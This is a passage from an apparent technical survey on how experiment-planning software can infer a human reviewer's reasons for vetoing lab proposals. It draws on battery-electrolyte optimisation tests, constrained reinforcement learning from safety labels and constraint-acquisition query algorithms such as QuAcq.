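The assumption that g is smooth is questionable for vetoes. A two-week delivery limit can make one solvent acceptable and a very similar one unacceptable, and a smooth g can only approximate such a jump. The assumption that g stays fixed matters mainly for the handover guarantee, since the limit on regret doesn't depend on g. If a reviewer keeps changing the rules, the program could therefore ask more questions than the proof allows.

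### Four battery experts

Xu and colleagues tested COBOL with four experts who had post-doctoral-level knowledge of lithium-ion batteries. The aim was to find the electrolyte with the highest ionic conductivity, a measure of how readily ions move through it. Each of the four tasks had three adjustable variables, and functions fitted to published measurements replaced laboratory work. Each run started with three random measurements and ten expert labels, and the comparison covered 40 simulated experiments.

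Two of the tasks suited the experts. One used the standard electrolyte, which they knew well. They expected the best recipe to have about 30% ethylene carbonate and a salt concentration of 1 mole per litre. The other task replaced ethylene carbonate with methyl acetate, which none of them had worked with. They reasoned from its molecular structure that the best salt concentration would be about 1.5 moles per litre, and the true value was 1.35. COBOL did better than the plain optimiser and three earlier collaborative methods on both tasks. For methyl acetate, even the recipes the experts picked by hand did better than the plain optimiser.

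The experts were much less accurate about the other two electrolytes. For a polymer containing ceramic particles, they expected more ceramic to be better and a medium particle size to be best. In the data, a medium amount of ceramic was best, and smaller particles were always better. For an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid without a solvent, they expected conductivity to rise or fall steadily as each ingredient increased, but in the data it peaked at intermediate amounts. Their hand-picked recipes did worse than random ones on both tasks. COBOL gradually stopped relying on the experts and performed about as well as the plain optimiser. Two methods that gave the experts' judgments more weight, including the one by A V and colleagues, performed poorly.

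COBOL also stopped querying for labels partway through the experiments, while the other methods continued to the end. This is better evidence that COBOL saves effort than the handover proof is, though it comes from only four people.

The tests are less informative about vetoes. To compare the methods fairly, Xu and colleagues had each expert label 50 random recipes in advance, fitted their model of g to the labels and used it to estimate the expert's responses. The estimated responses came from the kind of function that COBOL assumes, and they couldn't change during a run. The experts also judged only how well a recipe would conduct. None had to refuse a promising recipe because the salt was reserved or the solvent was dangerous, so the tests don't cover rejections made for a mixture of reasons.

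### The case for asking only yes or no

Xu and colleagues argue that experts' knowledge is often qualitative. A chemist may recognise an unpromising recipe without being able to name the best one or describe the effect of each ingredient as a mathematical function. An accept or reject label lets the program use this knowledge without requiring a precise number. Labelling a recipe is also quick compared with the week or more needed to build and test a battery cell.

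A common alternative is to show the expert two experiments and ask which is better. As Xu and colleagues point out, programs that learn from such comparisons usually assume that the answers fit a consistent ranking. An expert who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, but real experts sometimes prefer C to A. These programs also assume that the expert can always choose, even between two experiments that are hard to compare.

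The COBOL paper recommends binary labels partly because COBOL did better than methods that used other kinds of feedback. That is weak evidence for the labels themselves, since the methods also differed in how far they trusted the expert. In a more direct test with simulated experts, where only the feedback changed, naming the next experiment worked less well than accepting or rejecting the program's suggestion. These results support asking for a yes or no instead of a number. They don't show whether the expert should also explain a rejection, because the paper never compared rejections with and without reasons.

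Two newer methods continue this line of work. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) combines a model of expert preferences with a surrogate trained on earlier, related tasks. Users can choose a setting that ignores the preferences, whereas COBOL reduces its reliance on the expert automatically. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (2026) uses neural networks to choose experiments with the help of expert feedback that may or may not be useful. Both methods use experts to find good results faster rather than to record what a laboratory forbids.

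### One label for a whole procedure

A proposal may also be a sequence of steps, such as dissolving a salt, heating the solution, transferring it to a cell and washing the equipment. If the reviewer vetoes the whole procedure, the program can't determine which step was objectionable. Researchers face the same problem in *reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, to choose sequences of actions by trial and error.

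Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, train an agent whose evaluator labels a stretch of behaviour unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. The chance that the whole stretch is safe is then the product of the chances for the individual steps, just as the chance of approval was a product over independent constraints. When the stretch is long, this product approaches zero and training becomes unstable. For example, if each of 500 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the product is only 0.7%.

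Chirra and colleagues avoid the product by copying the label of the stretch to every step in it and training a classifier on the individual steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a step is the share of that step's appearances that were in safe stretches. It classifies the step as unsafe if that share is below one half.

Suppose a laboratory program did this with vetoed procedures. If heating a certain solvent appeared in five vetoed procedures and no approved ones, its share would be zero and the program would avoid it. If a harmless washing step appeared in six vetoed procedures and four approved ones, its share would be 40%, so the program would avoid that too.

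Under the elimination procedure for an error-free reviewer, a single approval would have cleared the washing step. Copying the labels discards this information, but it also makes one careless approval less harmful. Chirra and colleagues prove that if the labels are correct and the data cover every step, the classifier never mistakes an unsafe step for a safe one, because unsafe steps never appear in safe stretches. It can still classify safe steps as unsafe if they often occur near unsafe ones. More data or shorter stretches should reduce these errors, but only labelling each step separately is guaranteed to eliminate them.

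The paper tests the method on eleven simulated robot tasks. In seven, the agent earned roughly 80% or more of the reward achieved by the best run of a standard method that was given the true safety costs. In a task where a simple robot had to circle without leaving a permitted area, the agent broke the safety rule on 1.9% of steps. Two other methods that also learned from feedback broke it on 11.4% and 35.2% of steps, and the best run with known costs broke it on 0.4%.

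Labels for whole episodes were enough in seven of the tasks, including the circling one. Chirra and colleagues used a label for every step in the other four tasks and in three driving scenarios. Some of these tasks had small obstacles that the robot touched only briefly. In the driving scenarios, the untrained agent was so unsafe that an evaluator would have had to label every long stretch unsafe. A laboratory whose reviewer vetoes nearly every procedure would have the same problem, because the program would have almost no approved procedures for comparison.

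A script with access to the true costs supplied all the labels, so the results don't account for human mistakes. In one comparison, the method needed about 1,950 queries on average. A reviewer who judged twenty procedures a week would take almost two years to answer that many.

A later paper, *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), divides the blame differently, assigning the steps of an unsafe episode costs that add up to one. A vetoed ten-step procedure would contribute one unit of blame, whereas copying the label to every step would contribute ten. To find the bad step, the program still has to compare the procedure with others, because the rule would allow all the blame to fall on the heating or all of it on the washing. *TraCeS* (2025) also uses labels for whole episodes to learn how much each step contributed to a violation.

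### When a reason lapses

A rejection model is probably enough for a long campaign that varies the same ingredients on the same equipment under fixed rules. Future proposals will resemble past ones, so the program can avoid most vetoes even without the reviewer's reasons. The model becomes less reliable when the rules change.

Suppose the reviewer has vetoed eight recipes with the scarce salt, and then a new supply arrives. The model still predicts vetoes for that salt, so the program proposes recipes with other salts. The reviewer never gets a chance to approve the restocked salt, and more experiments with other salts won't correct the outdated prediction.

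The bonus that Gao and colleagues add for uncertain approvals won't help much either, because by then the model predicts a veto with high confidence. COBOL might eventually run a recipe with the salt as a plain candidate, but it would do so without querying the expert, so g would stay the same. It could also have run that recipe while the salt was still reserved.

Even an approval may barely change the prediction. If the model predicts the chance of a veto as the share of past recipes with this salt that the reviewer vetoed, one approval after eight vetoes lowers it from 100% to 89%. Elimination would flag the same approval as a contradiction if the salt was the only possible reason left for any of the earlier vetoes. A rejection model allows for inconsistent answers, so it would treat the approval as an exception.

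The reviewer's aims may change as well as the stock. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) notes that people may change their objective while an optimisation is under way. For objectives that vary over time, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes the handling of outdated data as the core research question. *Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) lists several approaches:

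- give older data less weight
- keep only the most recent data
- start again from an empty dataset
- remove data that no longer help to predict the current objective

That paper's tests gradually changed the importance of different molecular properties, and it acknowledges that real campaigns may have shifting constraints and abrupt changes. A restocked salt is an abrupt change. *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization Without a Metronome* (2025) describes starting afresh or keeping a fixed amount of recent data as suitable for nearly static problems. A stock list that changes every few months seems closer to that kind of problem.

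Xu and colleagues tried keeping only the five most recent labels. Their simulated expert became more accurate over time, so the older labels were less reliable. The results improved slightly at first, but the program asked the expert many more questions because it had discarded so much information.

The larger problem is that forgetting weakens every veto, whatever the reason for it. A veto that loses half its weight each month has an eighth left after three months. That may be appropriate for the scarce salt, but the heated solvent is as flammable as before. A rejection model can't reduce the weight of one veto and keep the other's unless its inputs distinguish the two. As the safety vetoes fade, the program will start proposing the same hazard again, and any of those proposals could get past the reviewer.

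A designer could instead tie forgetting to specific events, so that when the stock list shows a salt has been restocked, the program gives less weight to past vetoes of recipes that use it. But someone has to recognise that a shortage might have been the reason for those vetoes, so the designer still needs part of the list of candidate constraints that the rejection model was supposed to replace.

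The program can also submit perhaps one proposal in twenty from a region it has been avoiding, and tell the reviewer that the proposal is a check for outdated vetoes. An approval should then count for more than the old vetoes. The designer should exclude known hazards from these checks. The checks have to continue for as long as the rules can change. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) notes that sublinear regret is generally impossible when the objective changes over time. Something similar should apply to a reviewer's rules, since a program that stops checking can't discover the next change.

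### Moving to new materials

A change of materials is less of a problem if the program can detect that they are new. Suppose a laboratory moves from liquid electrolytes to polymers. If the inputs show that the polymers are unlike anything the reviewer has judged, COBOL's interval for g will be wide and the program will query the reviewer again. But two materials can have similar inputs and differ in something the inputs omit, such as price, and the model will then predict vetoes that the reviewer would not issue.

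Chirra and colleagues had some success transferring safety costs between simulated robots. They learned the costs with a simple robot, deliberately leaving out information about the robot's own movement and keeping only information about the task and surroundings. They then used these costs to train a different robot, called Doggo, on the same circling task. Doggo broke the safety rule on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when trained with the true costs, though it also earned less reward.

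A laboratory could do something similar by predicting rejections from boiling points, temperatures and equipment bookings, which mean the same thing when the chemistry changes. But to choose those inputs, the designer must already know something about why the reviewer rejects experiments.

A rejection model may also carry over the wrong preferences. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study people who have different goals but agree on what is unsafe. They prove that a single model will rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour if there is enough data and the shared objection to unsafe behaviour is strong enough. But the model also learns people's individual goals. In simulations where one group contributed ten times as much data as the others, the model overrated the behaviour that group preferred. Similarly, if most of the vetoes in one campaign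 were about the scarce salt, a rejection model could learn this along with the safety rules and still predict vetoes for experiments that use the salt in the next campaign, after the shortage has ended.

### A hazard and a booking clash with the same weight

The rejection model also doesn't measure how serious a predicted objection is. In the battery tests, Xu and colleagues scaled the measured results to have a standard deviation of 1 and set λ to 1 at the start. If the program estimates g as 2, which means an 88% chance of rejection, the experiment has a handicap of two standard deviations. That handicap is the same whether the expert is worried about a fire or about a glovebox booked for the afternoon.

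A single λ can't suit both cases. A λ high enough to keep the program away from a dangerous experiment will also rule out promising experiments that only require a colleague to move a booking. If λ is lowered enough to let the program ask about the booking, a good enough predicted result can also outweigh the danger. COBOL's adjustments don't solve this, because λ falls after a series of acceptable candidates, and the penalty for hazards falls with it. Lin and Brown had a similar problem when they added a learned preference model to the reward for a new task, because performance depended heavily on the weight they gave the model.

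Multiplying by the chance of approval has the same weakness. The electrolyte at 80 °C ranked below the milder recipe because its expected improvement was only 8 units. With an expected improvement of 14, it would score 2.8, and the program would propose it despite an 80% chance of a veto. That is reasonable if the likely objection is a booking clash, since the reviewer can ask a colleague to move. If the objection is a fire hazard, the experiment would go ahead unless the reviewer caught the problem.

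Designers can reduce this risk by enforcing known safety limits as fixed rules and using the rejection model only for other objections. But a veto without a stated reason doesn't show whether the reviewer has found a new hazard. Unless someone recognises the hazard and adds a rule for it, the veto goes into the rejection model along with those caused by booking clashes.

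## Proposing follow-up experiments that separate the possible reasons

When a reviewer rejects an experiment without giving a reason, the program can learn more about the reason by submitting altered versions, each of which breaks only some of the suspected constraints. The reviewer only needs to answer yes or no to each one. The laboratory doesn't have to run these follow-ups, so they take some of the reviewer's time but use no materials.

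Suppose a vetoed experiment breaks eight candidate constraints and exactly one of them applies. Testing them one at a time could take seven answers, so the program tests half of them at once. It proposes a version that breaks constraints 1 to 4 and satisfies the rest. If the reviewer rejects it, the constraint that applies is among 1 to 4, and otherwise it is among 5 to 8. The next version breaks two of the remaining four constraints, and the one after that breaks one of the remaining two. Three answers are enough because each one halves the list.

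If the reviewer applies two of the eight constraints, halving still finds only one of them. Suppose constraints 2 and 7 apply. The reviewer rejects the version that breaks 1 to 4, so the program searches that half and ends at 2. None of the reviewer's three answers shows that 7 also applies. The program will learn that another constraint applies only if it fixes constraint 2, resubmits the experiment and receives another veto.

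### How QuAcq narrows down a "no"

In constraint acquisition, a program learns rules from examples that a user accepts or rejects, because the typical user can tell a good timetable from a bad one but can't write the rules in the form that scheduling software needs. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm for this called QuAcq (Quick Acquisition).

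QuAcq starts with a list of candidate constraints. It builds an example that satisfies every constraint it has learned so far but breaks at least one remaining candidate. If the user accepts the example, QuAcq removes every candidate the example breaks. If the user rejects it, QuAcq submits parts of the same example, called *partial queries*. The user only has to say whether the part breaks a constraint, not whether it could be completed into a full solution, which is a much harder question.

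Tsouros and Stergiou work through an example with eight variables, which is easier to follow if the variables are exams and their values are time slots. Exam 1 must not share a slot with exam 2 or exam 3, and exam 3 must not share one with exam 4. The program doesn't know this, and proposes putting exams 1, 2 and 3 in the same slot and the other five in slots of their own. The user says no. QuAcq then submits four parts of the timetable:

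1. Exams 1 to 4: no.
2. Exams 1 and 2: no.
3. Exam 1 alone: yes.
4. Exam 2 alone: yes.

The problem disappears when either exam is missing, so the broken rule must involve both. QuAcq has not yet detected the clash between exams 1 and 3.

Bessiere and colleagues prove that this search takes at most 2 × s × log₂ n questions, where s is the number of variables in the broken rule and n is the number in the example. For a rule about two variables out of 1,000, the limit is about 40 questions. Doubling the example to 2,000 variables raises the limit by only four questions, because each halving removes so many variables.

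QuAcq then has to determine how the rule restricts those variables. Two exams might need different slots, or one might have to come before the other, so QuAcq tries different values for just those two. A laboratory program would face the same task once it learned that the temperature was the problem. If the reviewer rejects 80 °C and accepts 25 °C, repeatedly halving the gap locates the limit to within five degrees after four more answers.

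A follow-up can also break a different rule by accident. In an example from the QuAcq paper, the program is investigating a rule about three numbers. The user rejects a test that satisfies this rule because it breaks another rule about two of those numbers. QuAcq avoids the wrong conclusion by narrowing down the cause of each new "no" before using it as evidence. A laboratory program needs a similar check, since lowering the temperature might leave a salt undissolved and give the reviewer a new reason to refuse.

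### Finding all the broken rules at once

QuAcq learns one rule from each rejected example and then builds a new example. Other researchers later proposed MultiAcq as a more efficient alternative. It looks for every rule that the rejected example breaks by removing one variable at a time and repeating the query after each removal. In the exam example, it needs eight partial queries to find both clashes and establish that exams 2 and 3 can share a slot. MultiAcq needs many queries for large examples because the number of queries for each rule grows in proportion to the number of variables.

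Tsouros and Stergiou combined the two approaches in MQuAcq. After finding the clash between exams 1 and 2, MQuAcq searches for other clashes, first without exam 1 and then without exam 2, so the known clash can't cause another "no". MQuAcq narrows down any further rejection by halving, as QuAcq does.

They also removed questions that the program could answer without the user. In the exam example, exams 5 to 8 had slots of their own and broke no candidate constraint, so leaving them out could not have changed the user's answer. Questions about single exams were also unnecessary, because every candidate constraint concerned a pair. That leaves one useful partial query out of four.

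The table shows the average number of questions over ten runs on four of their test problems. "Trimmed" means without the predictable questions. Purdey is a logic puzzle about four families in a shop, and a Golomb ruler is a ruler on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart.

| Problem | Candidate constraints | QuAcq | MultiAcq | MQuAcq | QuAcq, trimmed | MQuAcq, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
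| Purdey | 264 | 282 | 234 | 269 | 170 | 149 |
| Golomb ruler | 1,254 | 7,585 | 2,368 | 6,350 | 1,552 | 961 |
| Exam timetable | 3,864 | 3,856 | 3,086 | 3,747 | 1,451 | 1,222 |
| Sudoku | 12,960 | 11,529 | 14,508 | 14,935 | 5,960 | 6,865 |

Most of the reduction in questions comes from skipping the predictable ones, which cut MQuAcq's total for the Golomb ruler by 85%. Looking for all the broken rules at once has less effect on the number of questions. It even seems to increase the number on the sudoku, although the trimmed MQuAcq also learned 801 rules there, compared with 648 for the trimmed QuAcq. Looking for all the broken rules at once helped more with computing time, since plain QuAcq took about eight times as long as plain MQuAcq on the sudoku.

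Even the easiest of these puzzles took 149 questions, which no laboratory reviewer would tolerate. Tsouros and Stergiou acknowledge that this many questions may seem too many for people to answer without errors, and point out that they started every run with no known rules. Bessiere and colleagues found that the number can fall dramatically if the user supplies some of the rules beforehand. A laboratory can supply its fixed safety limits. It also needs only an acceptable experiment, not a complete set of rules, so the short search after a single "no" is more relevant to it than these totals.

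### Choosing the most informative follow-up

Halving the list works best when all the suspects are equally likely. If some are more likely than others, the program should look for a follow-up that the reviewer is about equally likely to reject or approve. For an error-free reviewer who rejects it with probability q, the answer gives this much information on average:

information = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

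The expected information from the reviewer's yes-or-no answer is 1 bit when the probability of approval, q, is one half, and zero when the answer is certain. Resubmitting the vetoed electrolyte unchanged would therefore yield no information, because the reviewer would veto it again.

The electrolyte broke A (the heated solvent), B (the reserved salt), C (the glovebox hours) and D (the repeated composition), with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Before the review, the probability of rejection was 0.654. If a follow-up breaks only B and C, the prior probability that at least one of them applies is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Dividing this by 0.654, as in the earlier formula for a single constraint, gives a 0.55 chance of rejection.

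| Follow-up breaks | Chance of rejection | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| D only | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| B only | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| B and D | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| B and C | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| A only | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| A and B | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The best choice is to break B and C. The program keeps the scarce salt and the long glovebox session, lowers the temperature to 25 °C and changes the composition to one that nobody has measured. Breaking only A is almost as informative, at 0.96 bits, so the better reason to choose the B-and-C version is that it has no known hazard. If the reviewer approved it by mistake and someone ran it, the laboratory would lose some salt and a colleague might lose a glovebox booking.

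If the reviewer rejects the B-and-C version, the program can next ask about B alone. A second rejection means B applies, and an approval means C does. If the reviewer approves the B-and-C version, the program can next ask about D alone. A rejection then means D applies, and an approval leaves A as the only possible reason. Two answers therefore always identify at least one constraint that applies. In about 35% of cases, they show whether each of the four applies, because A turns out to be the only one that does.

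A rejection of the B-and-C version also lowers the probability of A from 0.61 to 0.40, its value before the reviewer vetoed the original electrolyte. B or C is now enough to explain that veto, so it is no longer evidence against the heated solvent. But the reviewer hasn't said that heating the solvent is acceptable, so the program should still treat A as a possible safety concern.

It may not be worth testing every possible reason for a rejection. In Lindner and colleagues' example, a manufacturer wants the cookie with the fewest calories that at least 95% of customers like. Calories are easy to calculate, but customer trials are expensive, so the manufacturer shouldn't test a recipe if enough customers already like one with fewer calories. Their algorithm therefore concentrates on options whose acceptability is still uncertain and that would be better than the best option already shown to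 be acceptable.

A laboratory can apply the same principle. If the electrolyte would perform worse at 25 °C than a recipe the reviewer has already approved, there is little point in asking the reviewer about it unless the answer would help with later proposals. The algorithm itself wouldn't carry over directly, because it assumes a known objective and answers that are noisy numbers.

### How many questions several reasons take

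Halving eight candidate constraints took three answers because only one applied. Group testing also covers the general case, in which a reviewer applies K of H candidates. There are "H choose K" possible sets of constraints. Each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so in the worst case the program needs at least log₂(H choose K) questions, which is never less than K log₂(H/K). With 32 candidates of which four apply, there are 35,960 possible sets, so the program needs at least 16 questions.

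A simple scheme comes fairly close to that limit. The program divides the 32 candidates into four groups of eight and asks one question per group, about a proposal that breaks every constraint in it. When the reviewer rejects a proposal, repeatedly halving the group finds an applied constraint in at most three more questions, and one further question checks the rest of the group. Four applied constraints therefore take at most 16 more questions, for a total of 20, while testing each constraint separately takes 32. For H candidates and K applied constraints, the scheme needs at most K log₂(H/K) + 2K questions, which is on the order of K log(H/K).

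This depends on several assumptions:

- The program can build a proposal that breaks any chosen set of constraints and no others.
- The reviewer rejects a proposal exactly when it breaks at least one applied constraint.
- The reviewer makes no mistakes, and the rules stay the same during the questioning.
- Only a small share of the candidates apply, and the program has a rough idea of how many.

The scheme may not save questions when the list of constraints is short. If four of eight constraints apply, it may take 12 questions, while asking about each constraint separately takes eight. The savings can be large for long lists, but then it is also harder to build exactly the proposals the scheme requires.

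### Why half a protocol is hard to judge

A person may not be able to check a protocol with half of its steps missing, although they could still check a timetable with half of its exams missing for clashes. If the program removes the solvent and keeps "heat to 80 °C", the reviewer can't say whether the experiment is safe, because safety depends on what is in the cell.

The program can avoid this by replacing parts instead of deleting them. For example, it would replace the reserved salt in the electrolyte with an ordinary one and submit a complete recipe. The safest substitutes are values from experiments that the reviewer has already approved, though even these may break a constraint in a new combination. The program should therefore check each follow-up against all the candidate constraints, instead of assuming that it can only break ones that the original experiment broke.

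Tsouros and Stergiou argue that partial queries are easier to judge than complete ones, because they are shorter and the user has already seen the full example. They did not test this on people. A complete recipe with substitutions is no shorter than the original, but the reviewer will still recognise most of it, and the program can highlight the changes.

Some constraints can't be varied alone. If the scarce salt and the long glovebox session always occur together, the program can't propose a version that breaks only B or only C. It can still test the two together, which was already the most informative option. The program should choose among the follow-ups it can build, even if one it can't build would be better.

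A follow-up may also be acceptable but have no scientific purpose. Suppose the program replaces the salt, the temperature and the composition to isolate the glovebox hours. A reviewer who mistakes this follow-up for a real proposal might reject it as a waste of time, and the program would wrongly attribute the rejection to the glovebox hours. The screen should therefore ask whether the experiment would be allowed, not whether it is a good idea.

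People may be more lenient about a hypothetical experiment because they don't expect anyone to run it, so a "yes" to a hypothetical question should not authorise the experiment. To run it later, the program should submit it again as an ordinary proposal. Where possible, the program can avoid the problem by choosing follow-ups that are worth running in their own right, even if they are slightly less informative.

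### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

QuAcq, MultiAcq and MQuAcq all assume correct answers. In a halving search, one wrong answer can send the program to the wrong half of the list, where it will eventually settle on a constraint the reviewer doesn't apply. If the reviewer gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, the chance that all three answers in the eight-suspect example are correct is about 86%. At that error rate, each question also yields less information, at most 0.71 bits on average.

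The program can catch many of these errors with one more submission. After settling on a likely reason for the rejection, it resubmits the original experiment with only that problem fixed. An approval supports the conclusion and gives the laboratory an experiment it can run. A rejection means that an earlier answer was wrong, another constraint also applies, or the fix introduced a new problem, so the program should keep looking.

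The program could also repeat its questions. Tsouros and Stergiou describe older research on learning from queries that distinguishes *persistent* errors, where the same question always gets the same wrong answer, from errors that occur independently each time. For independent errors, taking the majority of three answers reduces a 5% error rate to about 0.7% but triples the number of questions. Repetition doesn't correct persistent errors, such as a reviewer overlooking that a solvent is flammable, so asking a second reviewer would be more useful for those.

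The same research allows "I don't know" as an answer. A laboratory should offer that option too, because a reviewer who can't judge a follow-up would otherwise have to guess. The program should record this answer as neither an approval nor a veto, and try a different version of the follow-up that the reviewer may find easier to judge.

Recent papers deal with only part of this problem. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a few accepted examples and infers rules that fit all of them. Some of those rules are coincidences. If two solved 4×4 sudokus both happen to have four different numbers on the main diagonal, the system may conclude that this is a rule. It therefore gives each rule a probability, asks questions designed to test that rule, and updates the probability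 with Bayes' theorem after each answer. If the evidence goes against a rule, the system looks for a valid version that covers fewer variables.

A laboratory program could make the same mistake. If every approved experiment so far has stayed below 40 °C, the program may infer a temperature limit that nobody applies. A follow-up at 50 °C that breaks no other possible constraint would test this. Probabilities could also allow for an occasional wrong answer if the designer included an error rate in the update. But testing one constraint at a time loses the efficiency of halving the list, so it makes most sense when the list is short or one constraint seems much more likely than the rest.

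In *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026), Simonis observes that researchers have only recently begun to study constraint acquisition with noisy data and have not yet clearly defined a realistic use for it. Reviewing experiments might be such a use. He cites a 2020 paper by Tsouros, Stergiou and Bessiere for questions that users can't answer. His own system learns from solved and failed examples but does not handle mislabeled ones.

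### Limiting the number of follow-ups

A series of nearly identical proposals is tedious to review, and a tired reviewer may approve or reject them without reading closely. The answers would become less reliable just when the program was relying on small differences between them. Simonis's list of future work includes how a user can provide useful information without facing too many or too repetitive questions.

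Until someone has measured this in a laboratory, a low fixed limit on follow-ups seems sensible. In the electrolyte example, two answers were enough to identify at least one constraint the reviewer was applying. The program might therefore propose at most two follow-ups after a veto, and none if it can easily replace the rejected experiment. It should propose more when the veto might be about safety, because a mistake there matters more than a lost booking. If it still has no acceptable version after those follow-ups, asking the reviewer for the reason is probably quicker than submitting a third variation.

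## Asking the reviewer to name the violated constraint

Codes, marks and free text all tell the program more than a bare veto does, but they support different conclusions.

### Codes, marks and sentences

A *code* is the easiest kind of reason for a program to use, because the designer has already decided which candidate constraints each code covers. For the electrolyte, "safety" can only mean constraint A (the heated solvent), since the proposal breaks no other safety constraint on the list. If the recipe also contained lithium perchlorate, "safety" could mean either of two constraints.

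The code also indicates how long a veto should count. For example, the program can drop a salt's "strategy" vetoes when new stock arrives but keep every "safety" veto.

Code lists work badly when the reviewer has a reason that nobody anticipated. A reviewer who refuses a recalled batch of solvent has to choose either the nearest code, "safety", or "other". "Other" is better because it prompts someone to look for a missing candidate constraint, whereas "safety" would lead the program to treat A as certain.

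A *mark* shows which variables are involved, so the program doesn't need a search like QuAcq's to find them, but it still has to find the rule. If the reviewer marks "80 °C", the objection is probably A, the only listed constraint that depends on temperature. But the reviewer might instead be worried that the salt will break down or that the cell's seal won't hold. Marks are useful for combinations, since a reviewer can highlight both the temperature and the overnight run to show that the problem is having the two together.

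With *free text*, the reviewer can state the rule itself, including its limits and exceptions, such as "not above 40 °C unless someone is in the room". The reviewer can also give a reason that is missing from the list. But the program has to interpret the text.

One way to do this is to have a language model translate the text and a statistical model choose the experiments, as in *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025). After each batch of experiments, the language model asks the user questions about the results. It then uses all the answers so far to judge which of two measured outcomes the user would prefer, and repeats this for many pairs, so a single sentence about what matters to the user can settle many comparisons. The system fits a Gaussian process to these judgments, allowing for some of them to be wrong, and uses it to choose the next batch.

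Kobalczyk and colleagues report that LILO did better than methods that learn from numbers or from pairwise choices, especially when feedback was scarce. Their test problems included car design and indoor temperature, with preferences defined by formulas or by invented characters such as a lightly dressed office worker. The feedback was about the results of experiments the system had already run, so LILO is a better model for objections about scientific value than for safety vetoes, which no result should outweigh.

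### What the reason "A" leaves open

Suppose the reviewer vetoes the electrolyte and names A as the reason, and that this reviewer always names A first when it applies. The reviewer would have named A whether or not B (the reserved salt), C (the glovebox hours) or D (the repeated composition) also applied, so the reason provides no evidence about them.

Once the reviewer names A, the probability of A rises to 1. A is enough to explain the veto, so B, C and D return to their priors of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is 1.91 bits, compared with 2.99 after the veto alone.

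Naming one violated constraint therefore doesn't rule out violations of others. If the program lowers the temperature to 25 °C and changes nothing else, the chance of another veto is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 42%. After a veto with no reason, the same change would have left a 65% chance of another veto. The reason helps, but a program that assumes the problem is solved will often be wrong.

Other reasons can be more informative. If the reviewer always works through the constraints in the order A, B, C, D and names the first that applies, a later letter also clears the earlier ones:

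| Reason given | Chance after a veto | What the program learns | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | A applies | 1.91 |
| B | 0.18 | B applies, A does not | 1.19 |
| C | 0.15 | C applies, A and B do not | 0.47 |
| D | 0.06 | D applies, the others do not | 0 |

On average, the reason removes 1.53 bits of uncertainty, more than any yes-or-no answer could.

These figures depend on how the reviewer chooses which constraints to name. If the reviewer picks one of the violated constraints at random, an answer of "A" makes the others slightly less likely to have been violated, because a reviewer with several objections might have named a different one. B and C then fall to 0.12 and D to 0.06. If the reviewer ticks every violated constraint and never misses one, a tick next to A alone means that B, C and D were not violated.

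The form should state whether it wants the decisive reason or every reason. It could ask for the decisive reason and separately for any others. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) counts the decisive reason for each rejection separately from every reason cited. The form also needs to distinguish "this is fine" from "I didn't check", since an empty box could mean either.

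### Giving the reason by comparison with an earlier case

A reviewer's reason is easier to interpret if the program first shows why it predicted approval. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) study a form of teaching in which the learner classifies a new case and cites an earlier case as justification. If the classification is wrong, the teacher gives the right answer and names a feature that separates the two cases.

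In their example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and gives "lives in water" as the difference. This feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It doesn't separate all fish from all mammals, since whales also live in water.

Dasgupta and colleagues contrast this with *predictive* feedback, where someone labels a document "politics" and highlights a word such as "filibuster". A mark on a rejected proposal is closer to predictive feedback when there is nothing to compare the proposal to. A program that took the mark on "80 °C" as a general sign of trouble might avoid heating anything. If the program had cited an approved recipe with the same solvent at 25 °C, the same mark would mean that the solvent is acceptable at 25 °C but not at 80 °C.

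The cited case also limits which constraints the reviewer can name. Suppose the reviewer had already approved the experiment that breaks A and C, and the program cited it when it proposed the electrolyte. Both experiments heat a flammable solvent and overrun the glovebox booking, so neither problem can explain why the reviewer approved one and rejected the other. Of the listed constraints, only the reserved salt and the repeated composition can explain the difference.

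The learning algorithm keeps a list of earlier cases, each with conditions for when it counts as a precedent. When a precedent leads to a mistake, the algorithm adds a condition to it that excludes cases with the feature the teacher named. For example, after a veto for overheating, an approved recipe would remain a precedent only for experiments that stay below the temperature limit.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this algorithm makes at most m² mistakes if the cases fall into m groups, each with one label, and some single feature separates each pair of groups with different labels. This bound doesn't depend on the number of available features, which can be infinite. In a demonstration with 101 animals in seven classes, one run made 14 mistakes, although the simulated teacher picked separating features at random.

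A variant for two classes makes at most m(k + 1) mistakes when the rule for one class consists of m alternatives with k conditions each. For example, if a reviewer vetoes an experiment for any of five reasons, each of which requires two conditions to hold together, such as breaking both A and C, the limit would be 15 mistakes.

### One mistake or infinitely many

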